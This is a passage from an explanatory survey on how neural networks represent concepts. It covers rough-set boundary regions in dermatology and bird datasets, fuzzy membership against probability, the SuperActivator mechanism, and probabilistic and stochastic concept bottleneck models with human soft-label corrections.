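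The theorem bounds any label predictor that receives the annotations themselves, including one in a model whose concept predictions are all correct or in a model where a doctor has replaced all seven predictions with the annotated values. We can get a similar bound for any trained encoder by grouping the images by predicted profile instead of annotated profile and counting again. No hard label predictor on top of that encoder can exceed this bound, but the bound is specific to that encoder, and another training run could raise or lower it.

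Even for annotated concepts, the 92.1 percent accuracy ceiling applies only to the 1,011 images taken together. Nápoles and colleagues point out that the training, validation and test portions each have their own ceiling. If two conflicting images land in different portions, neither portion contains the conflict. A test accuracy above 92.1 percent would therefore not prove that a model had used information from outside the concepts.

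### Profiles with only a few images

A profile in Derm7pt contains 3.3 images on average. Consistent profiles average 2.8 images and inconsistent ones 6.1, as we would expect if many profiles, like those of Pawlak's heart patients, were consistent only because they are small. Nápoles and colleagues do not report how many profiles have just one image, but there are probably many, given these low averages.

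Suppose that a quarter of all lesions with a certain profile are melanomas. The chance that a random sample contains only one kind of lesion, so that the profile looks consistent, depends heavily on its size:

| Images in the profile | Chance of looking consistent |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 10 | 6% |

Small profiles also inflate the ceiling, because the formula sets the answer for each profile after the diagnoses are known. Even if the seven concepts were unrelated to the diagnosis, profiles of three images each would give an average ceiling of 81 percent, well above the 75 percent from always giving the same answer. The best accuracy that the annotated concepts can support for new patients is therefore probably below 92.1 percent. Shuffling the diagnoses among the 1,011 images and recalculating the ceiling would show how much of it comes from small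 profiles.

Profile size also undermines one of the study's arguments about the cause of the conflicts. For each mixed profile, Nápoles and colleagues calculate a conflict ratio, the share of images with the less common diagnosis. They attribute ratios below 0.2 to annotation noise and take the average of 0.31 as a sign of genuine uncertainty. But a single mislabelled image gives a ratio of 0.5 in a profile of two images and 0.25 in a profile of four. A mixed profile needs at least six images for its ratio to fall below 0.2, and four of the five profiles the study lists as most ambiguous contain only two.

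A data set can also look consistent because of how researchers processed its labels. In the usual version of CUB, the bird data set, every photograph of a species gets the concepts that annotators marked for most photographs of that species. Each species then has its own profile, so the boundary region is empty and the ceiling is 100 percent. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels differ from the annotations of individual photographs for about 18 percent of image–concept pairs. Sometimes the feature is out of view or the bird looks different from most of its species.

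### Grouping continuous activations

Most networks have no concept layer, so an analyst using rough sets has to start from ordinary activations, which almost never match exactly. The same problem arises in information theory, where researchers avoid it by adding noise to the activations or rounding them, according to *Shannon observables* (2025).

An analyst can divide each activation into ranges, treat inputs within some distance of each other as similar, or run a clustering algorithm. Researchers already do all of these for other purposes. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a neuron's activations into five ranges, because using more produced near-duplicate explanations. *RGANN* (2010), a method for extracting rules from small networks, merges activations that differ by less than a chosen threshold. *Neural Activation Patterns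 (NAPs)* (2022) clusters whole activation vectors to find groups of inputs that a layer processes similarly.

The boundary region depends heavily on the choice. Suppose six images produce activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 in one unit of a network. The images at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 show something striped, and the others do not.

| How the analyst groups the images | Images in the boundary region of "striped" |
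| --- | --- |
| Ten bins of width 0.1 | 0 |
| Three bins, with cuts at 0.35 and 0.65 | 2 |
| Four bins of width 0.25 | 4 |
| Two bins, with a cut at 0.35 | 4 |
| Two bins, with a cut at 0.5 | 6 |
| Similar if at most 0.05 apart | 0 |
| Similar if at most 0.1 apart | 4 |
| Similar if at most 0.3 apart | 6 |

The network and the labels are the same in every row. With two bins, moving the cut from 0.5 to 0.35 removes two images from the boundary region. Four bins leave more images in the region than three, so the rule that finer bins give a smaller region holds only when the analyst subdivides existing bins.

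With many activations, binning almost always produces an empty boundary region. A layer of 50 units with each activation cut into two bins has 2^50 possible profiles, about 10^15, so most images will be alone in their profile. Clustering avoids this because the analyst sets the number of groups, but the size of the boundary region then depends on that number and on how the algorithm measures distance, and training changes the distances between representations.

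To test a grouping, an analyst can choose the groups using one set of images and then count how often a second set contradicts them, for example when an unstriped image falls in a group that had only striped ones. If the groups are too fine, many images in the second set will fall in no existing group. This check would rule out the worst groupings, but several reasonable ones may pass and still give boundary regions of different sizes.

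### Rough neural networks and readable twins

Researchers have combined rough sets with neural networks since the 1990s, though mostly to improve predictions. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, cite a 1996 paper by Pawan Lingras as an early example and describe the rough neuron, which suits inputs that come as a range, such as a day's lowest and highest temperature. A rough neuron consists of two ordinary neurons with separate weights. The larger of their two outputs is the upper bound U and the smaller is the lower bound L, and the neuron passes on a weighted sum:

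output = α · U + β · L

A rough autoencoder is a network built from such neurons that learns to reproduce its own input. Researchers have used rough autoencoders to forecast wind speed.

This formula does not group indiscernible inputs or approximate a concept, despite the name "rough neuron". If L is 0.2, U is 0.6 and both weights are 0.5, the neuron outputs 0.4, which does not show the next layer how far apart the bounds were. Guo and colleagues say that rough neurons capture uncertainty in a network's parameters, but a lower bound of 0.2 does not mean that the input certainly belongs to any concept.

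Other hybrids do use Pawlak's approximations, but on the input data. *Rough extreme learning machine* (2017) divides the training data with rough sets and trains separate neurons on the lower and upper approximations. Marwala and Crossingham (2007), in *Bayesian Approach to Neuro-Rough Models for Modelling HIV*, estimated the risk of HIV infection from a survey of pregnant women in South Africa, with inputs such as age, education and number of pregnancies. They sampled many combinations of network weights and ways to cut the inputs into four partitions, favouring those that fitted the data with few rules, and averaged the predictions. The combined model got 62 percent right, the same as a plain neural network, while rough sets alone got 58 percent.

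None of this describes the concepts inside a network, but Marwala and Crossingham's sampling suggests a way to handle the choice of bins. Applied to activations, it would give a range of boundary regions instead of one that depends on a single arbitrary cut.

Rough set analyses of what a network has learned were still rare in 2025 and 2026. The Derm7pt study analyses annotations, and Rasouli and Karamikabir select among attributes already supplied. The closest example is a small demonstration by Pancerz, Kulicki and colleagues (2025) in *Readable Twins of Unreadable Models*. They trained a simple network to recognize handwritten digits and clustered the activations that 48,000 training images produced in each layer. The resulting table has one row per image and one column per layer, and each entry records the image's clusters at that layer.

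They used the table to build a graph showing how images flow from the clusters of one layer to those of the next, and finally to a digit. Suppose a cluster in the last hidden layer contains 200 images, 150 of them threes, and the data contain 600 threes in all. The connection from this cluster to "three" has a certainty of 150/200, or 0.75, and a covering of 150/600, or 0.25. Certainty is the same as rough membership, so a cluster with a certainty of 1 lies inside the lower approximation of "three". Pancerz and colleagues combined the two numbers into a confidence score (here 0.375) and searched for the paths through the network with the highest confidence.

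The graph is meant to be a readable "twin" of the network, but the demonstration doesn't show how closely the two match. Pancerz and colleagues present example paths without measuring how often the graph predicts the network's output or how large the boundary regions are, and they don't test other numbers of clusters. The clusters are also unnamed, so a person has to look at the digits in each one and guess what they share.

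Two related methods count mixed groups without using rough sets. *Cluster Flow* (2023) sorts clusters of hidden activations into pure ones, whose members share a label, and mixed ones. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) divides the representations at each stage of a network into as many clusters as there are classes, and calculates the average number of classes per cluster. If the average is 1, every cluster is pure and every class has an empty boundary region. The paper uses this average to choose the depths at which to teach the network general and specific concepts. Applying the same calculation to named concepts instead of classes would show at which layers a concept's boundary region shrinks, though only for the chosen number of clusters.

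## Degrees of membership and the strength of activations

An analyst who bins or clusters activations ignores the differences within each group. The analyst can instead keep the numbers and treat a stronger activation as a higher degree of membership in the concept, though the evidence suggests that activations are at best a rough guide to membership. Under this interpretation, a photograph that scores 0.9 for "striped" would be almost fully striped, and one that scores 0.4 would be partly striped. Fuzzy set theory, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, provides the mathematics for such degrees.

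### Fuzzy sets

An ordinary set either contains an object or doesn't. A fuzzy set has a membership function μ, which gives every object a degree of membership from 0 to 1. Suppose a vessel is fully a cup if its opening is at most 8 centimetres wide, and the degree falls evenly to 0 at 12 centimetres. For an opening of w centimetres between these limits:

μ_cup = (12 − w) / 4

A vessel 10 centimetres wide is then a cup to degree 0.5. A cut-off turns the fuzzy set back into an ordinary one. With a cut-off of 0.5, only vessels up to 10 centimetres wide are cups.

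The usual rules for combining degrees are:

not A: 1 − μ_A

A and B: the smaller of μ_A and μ_B

A or B: the larger of μ_A and μ_B

Zadeh also proposed rules for adverbs. "Very" squares a degree and "slightly" takes its square root, so someone who is tall to degree 0.5 is very tall to degree 0.25. All these rules need a membership function. Misra and Rayz point out that experts usually write this function by hand, and that doing so is one of the hardest steps in building a fuzzy system. A network that supplied the function would therefore be useful.

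### Half a cup and a hidden cup

A vessel in full view whose shape is exactly halfway between a cup and a bowl is a cup to degree 0.5. If a coin toss decided whether a closed box holds a perfect cup or a perfect bowl, the hidden vessel is a cup with probability 0.5. Opening the box changes this probability to 0 or 1, but looking longer at the visible vessel doesn't change its degree of membership. A café owner who bought a hundred such boxes would get about fifty good cups, while a hundred vessels like the visible one would all be poor cups.

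The two numbers also combine differently. Suppose the visible vessel is large to degree 0.5 and a second coin toss decided whether the hidden vessel would be large or small.

| Statement | Visible vessel (degree) | Hidden vessel (probability) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is a cup | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It is a cup and it is large | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| It is a cup and it is not a cup | 0.5 | 0 |
| It is a cup or it is not a cup | 0.5 | 1 |

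The fuzzy rule uses only the two degrees of membership, but the probability of 0.25 also depends on the two tosses being independent, much as rough membership in "blue cup" depended on which vessel was blue.

If an object is a cup to degree 0.5, "it is a cup and it is a cup" and "it is a cup and it is not a cup" both combine 0.5 with 0.5, so any rule that uses only the degrees must give both statements the same value. Taking the smaller degree gives 0.5 for both, and multiplying the degrees, as some fuzzy logicians do, gives 0.25 for both. If the repetition should get 0.5 and the contradiction 0, no such rule can be right.

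Defenders of the fuzzy rule can accept that a contradiction is half true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, experiments suggest that people are as willing to say a borderline case is both one thing and its opposite as to say it is neither. The entry also reports the objection that the fuzzy rule for "or" doesn't explain why hedging helps. If a man is borderline tall, we can't sincerely call him tall, and we can't sincerely call him average, but we can call him "tall or of average height". The rule makes this hedged statement no truer than the truer of its two parts.

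The philosopher Stephen Schiffer has defended something like the fuzzy "and" for confidence in vague statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald is borderline old and borderline bald. Schiffer thinks we should be as confident that Donald is old and bald as that he is old. But we should be less confident that he is old, is bald and has an even number of hairs, as with ordinary probabilities. A statement that mixes vague and precise parts therefore seems to need both kinds of rule. Dorothy Edgington has proposed a theory in which the degree of a combined statement doesn't depend only on the degrees of its parts, so the table tests only the usual fuzzy rules.

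A probability can also describe the vessel we can see. Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, replied to a well-known example in which James Bezdek contrasted membership with probability. They argued that probability can be used in a way much closer to how Bezdek used membership. One such probability is that of a randomly chosen speaker calling the vessel a cup. Like a degree of membership, it stays at 0.5 however closely we examine the vessel. But it is a probability about speakers, the same kind of quantity that Labov's formula for naming cups describes.

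### Three views of a borderline case

Whether 0.5 is a correct report about the visible vessel depends on what vagueness is. Philosophers disagree about this, and the main accounts imply different correct reports.

On a degree theory, such as Zadeh's or Nicholas Smith's, "it is a cup" is itself true to degree 0.5. A network that output 0.5 would be exactly right, and one that output 0.4 would be slightly wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry, defenders of this view have to explain what a degree of truth is and justify choosing one number over its neighbours. They also usually assume that any two statements can be ranked by how true they are, but it is not obvious whether a certain vessel is more of a cup than a certain man is bald.

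Supervaluationists, whose view Wolski used to defend rough sets, hold that "it is a cup" is neither true nor false of the vessel, because some acceptable ways of making the word "cup" precise include the vessel and others exclude it. "It is a cup or it is not a cup" is still true, because it holds however we make the word precise. On this view, the correct report is that whether the vessel is a cup has no settled answer, and a score of 0.5 could at most represent disagreement between these precise meanings.

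Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that there is a sharp line between cups and other vessels but we can't know where it is. Williamson argues that knowledge requires a margin for error. If the line were at 10.01 centimetres, someone who judged a 10-centimetre vessel to be a cup would be right only by luck. On this view the vessel either is a cup or isn't, and 0.5 can only represent our ignorance of which. The visible vessel is then like the hidden one, except that nobody can find out whether it is a cup.

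We can't tell which account is right from the shape of a scoring curve. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) models "tall" as having a threshold that varies around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that a man's height exceeds the threshold is about 16 percent at 175 centimetres, 50 percent at 180 and 84 percent at 185. These values lie on a smooth S-shaped curve, much like a linear probe's. A degree theorist could draw the same curve and call it a membership function. Égré thinks that vagueness combines open meaning with ignorance, since a person judging whether Safia is tall may be unsure of both her height and the threshold.

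### Four premises

Interpretability researchers often colour the words of a text or the parts of an image by their activation along a concept vector. It is natural to read a paler colour as less of the concept. This reading depends on four premises:

1. The concept applies by degree.
2. The more the concept applies to an input, the higher the input's activation along the concept vector.
3. Nothing else raises or lowers that activation.
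4. The scale has fixed ends and even steps, so an activation halfway between "not at all" and "fully" means half membership.

If all four hold, the activation becomes a degree of membership once we rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Concepts such as "warm" and "cup" apply by degree, but "prime number" doesn't, and "contains a person" rarely does. When a concept doesn't apply by degree, an intermediate activation can only reflect doubt or noise. Researchers can't tell from the activation alone which kind of concept it represents, so they have to know this already.

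The premise of even steps fails for an ordinary linear probe. Suppose w · a + b is 0.5 for some vessel, giving a score of 0.62. Doubling the weights and the constant raises the score to 0.73, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it to 0.99, but neither change affects the concept boundary or the ranking of vessels. Training chooses the steepness that best fits the labels. If every training example is a clear case and a flat boundary separates them perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, and only a penalty on large weights stops the steepness from growing. The researcher sets that penalty, so the vessel's apparent degree of membership in the concept "cup" depends partly on the researcher's choice.

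Without even steps, an activation can still rank inputs by how far the concept applies. Whether it does so is an empirical question.

### Comparisons with human judgments

Misra and Rayz (2021) made an early attempt to find membership functions in a language-processing network. They built 13,410 sentence pairs from temperatures in Fahrenheit, in Celsius or without a unit. The curve for "hot" came close to the square of the curve for "warm". Squaring represents "very" in Zadeh's scheme, so this would make "hot" mean "very warm". However, Misra and Rayz tried only powers of the "warm" curve, and a "hot" curve that began at higher temperatures might have fitted as well. The pattern did not extend to the cold words. At 50 degrees Celsius, which is very hot, the scores leaned towards "cold", perhaps because 50 degrees Fahrenheit is cool and the network seemed to treat temperatures without a unit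 as Fahrenheit. The scores came from the network's output, so the study did not test concept vectors.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested directions inside language models. They used sentences about events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. Baking a cake inside a freezer, for example, is impossible, while baking one inside a sigh is inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the representations of matched sentences to get a vector. They then fitted a statistical model that used a sentence's position along three of these vectors to predict how people would classify it. The table shows three of the statistical model's predictions, based on the language model Gemma-2-9B.

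| "Someone is about to stay awake for ..." | Predicted share answering "possible" | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 5 days | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The order is right, and the doubtful case falls in the middle. More generally, people disagreed more about sentences that lay between the clusters of clear cases. This is the best evidence that activations can rank inputs as people do. But the statistical model learned its scale from people's answers, so the match in numbers doesn't show that the network's own scale has even steps. The share of people who place a sentence in a category is also not the sentence's degree of membership. People have stayed awake for more than five days, so the split over that sentence may reflect ignorance more than vagueness.

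The vectors also differed in how closely they followed a single property. Positions along the probable–improbable vector correlated well with people's ratings of how likely an event was, and less well with anything else. Positions along the improbable–impossible vector correlated with likelihood, ease of imagining and grammaticality, among other things. An intermediate position on this vector could therefore have several causes, contrary to the premise that only one property affects the activation.

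Comparisons with typicality ratings are less favourable. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than forty language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. Clusters of the models' word representations matched the human categories fairly well, averaging about 0.55 at each model's best layer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But an item's similarity to its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", correlated only weakly with human ratings of its typicality. Most rank correlations were below 0.2, though the older model BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer, so a layer that is good for locating a concept boundary may be poor for measuring degrees of membership.

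However, typicality differs from membership, since a penguin is an atypical bird but fully a bird. Shani and colleagues also measured similarity to a word instead of activation along a vector trained on examples. Their result is evidence against one simple way of reading degrees of membership from a network, but it does not show whether a trained concept vector would do better on borderline items.

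Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison with sparse autoencoders, measuring the overlap between the features active for an item and those active for its category. In most categories, the correlation between this overlap and typicality was close to zero. They recorded only whether a feature was active, so this doesn't test activation strength directly. They also added adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". But some of the noun's features switched off, so a feature's absence doesn't show that the concept is absent either.

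Rankings may be more reliable when the differences are large. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, found that language models identified the more typical of two items more accurately when the gap between them was wider. In *VAQUUM* (2025), people and models that process both images and text judged vague words such as "few" and "many" applied to images. The models' judgments partly followed the human pattern, but how closely depended on how the researchers elicited them.

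### Reliable signals in the tail

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which compute a separate representation for each token (a word, part of a word or a small patch of an image). In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined how strongly tokens activate along concept vectors. They compared tokens that annotators had marked as belonging to a concept with tokens from images or texts where the concept was absent.

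The two groups overlapped heavily. Even at the layers that separated them best, only about 40 percent of the in-concept tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the out-of-concept tokens. If one token in ten belongs to the concept, a token above this threshold has a 69 percent chance of belonging, so a high activation is strong evidence for the concept. A low or middling activation is only weak evidence against it, because a token below the threshold still has a 6 percent chance of belonging.

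In one photograph, a dog appears in a car mirror. The vectors for "animal" and "person" both respond to the dog, although the picture contains no person. Many patches of the car score no higher for "car" than the background does. Only a few extreme activations, which Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators, separate the concepts that are present from the absent ones.

These extreme tokens are rare, but most images that contain a concept have at least one. Goldberg and colleagues therefore treated a concept as present whenever the highest-scoring token passed a threshold. They measured the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this method scored 0.83, against 0.69 for asking the model directly and 0.67 for averaging over all tokens. This was the largest gain over the best alternative, at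 0.14, and the gains on five other data sets ranged from 0.06 to 0.12. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5 to 10 percent of in-concept tokens passed the threshold, but features from sparse autoencoders gave similar results wherever the threshold was set.

Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern by attention, the operation through which each token collects information from the others. They consider an attention head (one of many such units in each layer) that reads a concept's direction and writes back along it. If s_i is the activation of token i, the head updates it as follows:

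new s_i = s_i + λ · Σ_j α_ij s_j

The weights α_ij add up to 1 for each token i and are proportional to e^(γ · s_i · s_j), where λ and γ are positive constants. A token with a high activation gives most of its weight to tokens with high activations, including itself, so the head adds a large number to its activation. A token with an activation near zero spreads its weight evenly, so the head adds little. The head therefore widens every gap between activations. When most activations are low and a few are high, it widens the gaps at the top fastest.

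As an invented example, take 98 tokens with activation 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and set both constants to 1. Repeating the update gives:

| Updates | Each of the 98 tokens | Middle token | Top token | Middle ÷ top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.16 | 2.73 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.72 | 5.28 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 6.93 | 10.56 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 2.87 | 17.49 | 21.13 | 0.83 |

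At first the top token moves further ahead. By the third update, the middle token puts nearly all its weight on the top one, so both increase by almost the same amount and their ratio moves towards 1. Goldberg and colleagues prove that both phases occur in this simplified setting, and argue that real networks have too few layers for the levelling to dominate. In every model they studied, they found heads aligned with each concept, and disabling these heads shrank the gap between the extreme tokens and the rest more than disabling random heads did. They don't explain why a few tokens start ahead.

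If activations grow in this way, a mid-range activation is a poor measure of partial membership. The middle token's activation starts at half the top token's, falls to a third of it and then rises to more than four fifths, although the image hasn't changed. A researcher who treated these ratios as degrees of membership would get a different answer at each layer.

One could still read activations as degrees of membership by taking the highest activation in an image as the degree for the whole image. In the simplified setting, the update never reverses the order of two tokens in the same image, so it preserves the ranking within an image. It may still change the ranking between images, because each token's activation depends on the others around it. If we replace the top token in the example with another ordinary one, the middle token reaches only 1.07 after two updates instead of 1.72, and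 1.23 after four instead of 17.49. A vessel halfway between a cup and a bowl might therefore have a higher activation for "cup" when it stands next to a perfect cup.

Goldberg and colleagues used yes-or-no labels, so their data can't show whether the highest activation declines gradually as a cup turns into a bowl. Researchers could test this with a series of drawings that range from cup to bowl, collecting graded human judgments of each and showing every vessel both alone and beside a clear cup.

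## The probability that a concept is present

A score may be a good probability even if it is a poor measure of degree of membership. Designers of concept bottleneck models intend the scores to be read as probabilities. For each concept, the model outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and training pushes p towards the probability that the concept is present. How close p gets depends on the labels and on what other information p carries.

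### One number for two kinds of uncertainty

For each concept, the encoder computes a logit, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into p. The usual training loss for one example is −log p if the concept's label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. Suppose the encoder gives the same logit to ten photographs, seven of them labelled "blue wing". Their total loss is −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. With enough data, p is therefore the share of positive labels among inputs to which the encoder gives the same logit, much like rough membership.

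A yes-or-no variable with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so this variance looks like a natural measure of uncertainty. But it has two parts. Let q be the true rate of the concept among inputs like this one, and suppose the evidence leaves q uncertain, with an average of p. Then:

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The first term is ambiguity in the input and the second is ignorance in the model.

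| What the evidence shows about q | p | Ambiguity | Ignorance | p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| q is 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| q is 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row fits a photograph in which leaves hide the wing. The last fits a network that has seen too few birds to know whether this shade counts as blue. An ordinary concept bottleneck model outputs only p, so its user can't tell the rows apart. (Credal concept models, which come later, output a range instead.)

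### A cloud of points for each concept

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to represent the ambiguity separately. In their model, usually shortened to ProbCBM, the network maps an image to a normal distribution for each concept, in a small space that belongs to that concept:

z ~ N(μ, diag(s))

The network computes both the centre μ and the variances s from the image. Each space also has two learned anchor points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". A point z gets a higher probability the closer it is to the positive anchor:

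p(z) = σ(a · (‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

Here *a* is a learned positive constant. The model draws several points from the distribution and averages their probabilities. Its uncertainty score is the geometric mean of the variances, which grows with the volume of the cloud.

In a one-dimensional space with anchors at 1 and −1 and a = 2, a very narrow cloud at 0.8 gives a probability of 0.96. If the cloud is wide and the two points drawn are 1.8 and −0.2, their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.31, and the average falls to 0.65. A cloud centred on 0 gives 0.5 whether it is narrow or wide, so the width adds information that p alone doesn't show.

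Kim and colleagues say that such distributions mainly represent uncertainty in the data. The distributions do not measure the model's ignorance, because nothing in the training loss makes them widen for an image unlike any in the training set. The loss does include a penalty that pulls each distribution towards a standard width, which stops the variances from shrinking to zero.

Kim and colleagues first tried the model on images of coloured handwritten digits. Each digit was a concept, and the digits were paired so that an image could contain a 0 or a 1, for example, but not both. The model was confident about whether a 1 was present when it saw either digit, but uncertain when it saw neither, even though such an image plainly shows no 1. This is probably because the researchers covered random patches of the training images without changing the labels, so a missing digit might be a hidden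 1. The score therefore reflects doubt about the label more than about what is visible. The model is similarly uncertain about horns in a photograph of a deer that clearly has none, because the training labels describe whole species and mark every deer as horned.

They then covered a 64-by-64-pixel square in the middle of each CUB bird photograph and counted how often uncertainty rose. It rose for a larger share of photographs in ProbCBM than in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Larger patches and stronger changes of hue raised uncertainty further, and the photographs with the highest uncertainty had the most errors. The clouds made little difference to accuracy. ProbCBM classified species with 68.0 percent accuracy, compared with 67.7 percent for a version that used single points instead of clouds.

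When a person corrects a concept in ProbCBM, the positive or negative anchor replaces the sampled points. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first raised accuracy faster than correcting concepts in a random order. Correcting all the wrong concepts raised accuracy to 100 percent, which is unsurprising because each species in this version of CUB has its own concept profile.

### Correcting one concept and updating the others

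If a person tells a model that a bird is mainly yellow, a yellow crown becomes more likely too. ProbCBM misses this because it gives each concept a separate cloud. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use one joint normal distribution over all the logits:

η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), with concept i present with probability σ(η_i)

The diagonal of the matrix Σ contains the variance of each logit, and the other entries are covariances, which record how far two logits rise and fall together. Suppose a person corrects concept 1, which sets its logit to a new value η₁′. The standard formulas for a normal distribution then update concept 2:

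new mean of η₂ = μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁) · (η₁′ − μ₁)

new variance of η₂ = Σ₂₂ − Σ₂₁² / Σ₁₁

The person answers only yes or no, so the method has to choose η₁′. It picks the value that makes the answer most probable within a 99 percent confidence region around the model's estimate. For a single concept, this moves the logit by 2.58 standard deviations towards the answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. The person says that the bird is mainly yellow, which moves the logit for that concept from −1 to 1.58. The crown's logit rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, and its variance falls to 0.36. The probabilities are averages over the remaining spread in the logits.

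| | Mean logit before | Probability before | Mean logit after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly yellow | −1.0 | 0.30 | 1.58 | 1 (set by the person) |
| Yellow crown | −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.56 | 0.81 |

With a covariance of zero, the crown would have stayed at 0.40.

The jump to 0.81 is larger than the model's own distribution supports. If we drew many birds from the original distribution and kept only the mainly yellow ones, 49 percent of them would have a yellow crown, so 0.81 is not the probability of a yellow crown given a yellow bird. The method overshoots because it treats "yes" as a report of an unusually high logit. It would also have raised the crown's logit by the same 2.06 if the model had already been nearly sure that the bird was yellow. Large jumps may still help the model find the right species after few corrections.

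Vandenhirtz and colleagues wanted their method to find the species with few corrections, and it does. On CUB and on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images, each of the first corrections raised accuracy more than it did in the models they compared. Before any correction, the version that computes Σ for each image identified the bird species correctly in 69.9 percent of images, against 67.7 percent for an ordinary hard model. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning closer to the observed frequencies. The average gap was 1.9 percentage points on CUB, against 2.4 for the hard model, and 2.2 against 4.9 on CIFAR-10. But those frequencies come from the labels. CUB's labels describe species, and a second neural network, CLIP, produced the ones for CIFAR-10, so good calibration here doesn't establish that the probabilities match what each image shows.

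### Soft labels from people

These experiments assume that the person making the correction is right and certain. Collins and colleagues examined what happens when the person is wrong or unsure. The original CUB annotators had marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but a model requires a number as input. The benefit of a correction changed markedly with the number chosen for "probably". The words also don't show which other answers the annotator thought possible. Someone who marked "dagger-shaped beak" as "probably" may be hesitating only between dagger-shaped and pointed, or may have no idea.

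Collins and colleagues therefore collected graded answers. They recruited 89 people online and showed each person two bird photographs. For all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, participants ticked every option they found plausible and used a slider to rate how likely each one was. The resulting 4,984 soft annotations form a data set called CUB-S. About half of the photographs were ones the models consistently got wrong.

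Participants gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, judging by the usual labels for the species. Their most common answers were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where the bar started. Judging them by species labels is a little unfair. Someone who can't see a bird's tail and spreads the probability evenly has described the photograph well, but counts as badly calibrated because the species' tail is known.

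The researchers then fed these answers to trained models as corrections. Accuracy rose at first and then fell as the researchers added the less helpful answers, even when an idealized procedure used the correct species to pick the most helpful remaining answer at each step. Training on soft labels made from the original certainty words reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. The participants were members of the public and never worked with a model directly, so the results may not carry over to ornithologists or radiologists.

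A simulation showed the same pattern. The model had to count the ones among ten handwritten zeros and ones, and the researchers blurred each digit towards its opposite and softened its label to match. Models trained on hard labels performed poorly when given soft corrections, because their label predictors had been trained only on clear cases and had not learned to treat a value such as 0.6 as uncertain. Moderately soft training labels improved performance, but very soft ones reduced it. When the training data had labels for only half of the digits, corrections lowered the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

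Language models can use annotators' certainty words without converting them to numbers. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, gave three small language models a list of a bird's attributes from CUB and asked them to choose among seven, eight or nine species. They then repeated the test with the annotator's "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" beside each attribute. The average F1 score across species rose in all nine comparisons, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Models that could also see the photograph gained 2 points at most. A similar test used scenes such as parks and supermarkets, with confidence scores from a vision model. Results were 14 to 20 points better when the scores were matched to the right attributes than when they were mismatched, so the models were using the scores and not just responding to a longer prompt. People's stated doubts evidently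 contain useful information, and some of Collins and colleagues' trouble may come from turning those doubts into numbers.

### Does uncertainty rise when the bird is hidden?

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, repeated Kim and colleagues' test of covering part of the image and got a different result. They placed blocks of three sizes at random on CUB photographs. The variance p(1 − p) of an ordinary concept bottleneck model usually rose, while ProbCBM's uncertainty score stayed about the same overall and moved up or down with no clear pattern. ProbCBM's score was also often low for concepts that were hard to see. For one bird labelled as having a multicoloured tail, the ordinary model gave a probability of 0.50, while ProbCBM gave 0.00 with an uncertainty of 0.00.

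Two differences between the tests might explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues covered the centre of the photograph, where the bird usually is, while the second test covered random blocks, which may miss the bird. But every model in the second test faced random blocks, and only ProbCBM failed to respond. The training also differed. Penaloza and colleagues trained most of their ProbCBMs jointly, adjusting the encoder and the label predictor together, while Kim and colleagues trained the encoder first (sequential training), so the later result may partly reflect a change to the model. At the least, the width of the cloud is not a dependable sign that a concept is hard to see.

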